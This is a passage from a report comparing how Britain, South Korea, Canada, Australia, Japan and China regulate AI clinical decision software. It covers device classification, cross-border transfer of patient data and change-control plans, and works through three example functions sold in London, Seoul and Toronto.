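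Read literally, this could leave a text-only Function B outside device law in China while a much simpler image tool faced the strictest review. FDA's first criterion makes a similar distinction, but it is only one of four. China's 2022 rules on online consultations also forbid AI from taking a doctor's place and from generating prescriptions automatically. Public chatbots there have to meet separate rules for generative AI services.

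China generally requires health data to be stored in the country. A hospital that wants to send sensitive personal data abroad needs a government security assessment once the data cover 10,000 people in a year, and usually a standard contract or certification below that number. Manufacturers must apply again for significant algorithm changes, and China has no general scheme for approving such changes in advance.

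### The rules side by side

The second column asks about a model that suggests a treatment to a doctor from a patient's written record.

| Country | Is it a device? | May patient data leave? | Planned updates approved in advance? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Yes | Yes, to approved countries or under contract | Not yet | 2002 regulations in force; change plans and US, Canadian and Australian reliance in draft |
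| South Korea | Probably, if it analyses the patient's data | Yes on listed grounds, but stored medical records must stay | In principle | Digital products law and AI law in force; generative AI guideline not binding |
| Canada | Depends on whether it only supports judgement | Usually, with provincial conditions | Yes | Regulations in force; software and change-plan guidance not binding |
| Australia | Yes, but may be exempt from registration | Yes with safeguards, except My Health Record | No general scheme | Exemption in force, software rules under review |
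| Japan | Probably | With consent, to the EU or UK, or with equivalent protection | Yes | Change plans in law since 2020 |
| China | Possibly not, if it uses only text | Only with a contract, certification or assessment in most cases | No general scheme | 2021 classification principles and data laws in force |

### What international work has aligned

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which includes regulators from all six of these countries, the United States and the EU, has had the most influence on vocabulary and method. The EU's table of software classes comes from the forum's 2014 framework, which Canada also uses. In 2025 the forum adopted ten principles of good machine learning practice, including keeping training and test data separate and monitoring models in use.

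The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA agreed on five principles for predetermined change control plans in 2023. Plans should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. A company can therefore write one plan with the same tests and pass marks for several regulators, but it cannot get one approval for all of them, because each authority applies its own law and Great Britain has not yet adopted the power to review such plans. The principles do not settle whether a plan may cover a replacement model that nobody has built yet.

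In January 2024, the World Health Organization published guidance on large multimodal models, advising governments to have a regulator assess such models for use in health care and to require independent audits after release. The guidance is not binding, but it is a useful starting point for countries without a large device agency.

None of this work settles whether a product is a medical device, which is the first question a company asks. The same text-only treatment adviser can be a device in the United Kingdom, exempt from registration in Australia and outside device law in China, because each country defines a device for itself. The forum deals with device regulation, so it cannot align the rules on transferring patient data either. For a product built on a vendor's model, those rules may determine the choice of vendor before the company starts its device application.

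### Functions A, B and C in London, Seoul and Toronto

"Unchanged" here means the version sold in Munich, with a model hosted in the EU. We assume that the notified body has certified Functions B and C.

| Function | London | Seoul | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: discharge summary | Yes | No, although probably not a device | Probably |
| B: treatment suggestion | Yes, with the CE mark | No | Not without Health Canada's view |
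| C: insulin advice | Yes, with the CE mark | No | No |

London is the easiest market. Function A matches one of MHRA's examples of software that is not a device, and the CE mark covers the other two functions. The company must register those two with MHRA and, if it has no base in the UK, appoint a representative there. British law lets the hospital send data to the EU, so the company can keep the same hosting. When the vendor withdraws the model, a replacement that the notified body has accepted can be used in London too.

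In Seoul, Function A would need a retrieval store inside South Korea and new tests on Korean notes, since good results on German summaries are weak evidence of how it would perform on Korean ones. Functions B and C also need Korean approval, and the Korean ministry would handle a later model change separately from the European review.

The Toronto hospital would probably accept Function A as record-keeping software, subject to Ontario's privacy rules and its own tests. Function C is a device because it tells patients how much insulin to take, and the company needs a Canadian licence to sell it. Function B is worth asking Health Canada about before signing a contract. Its narrower American version is more likely to stay outside device law than the version sold in Munich.
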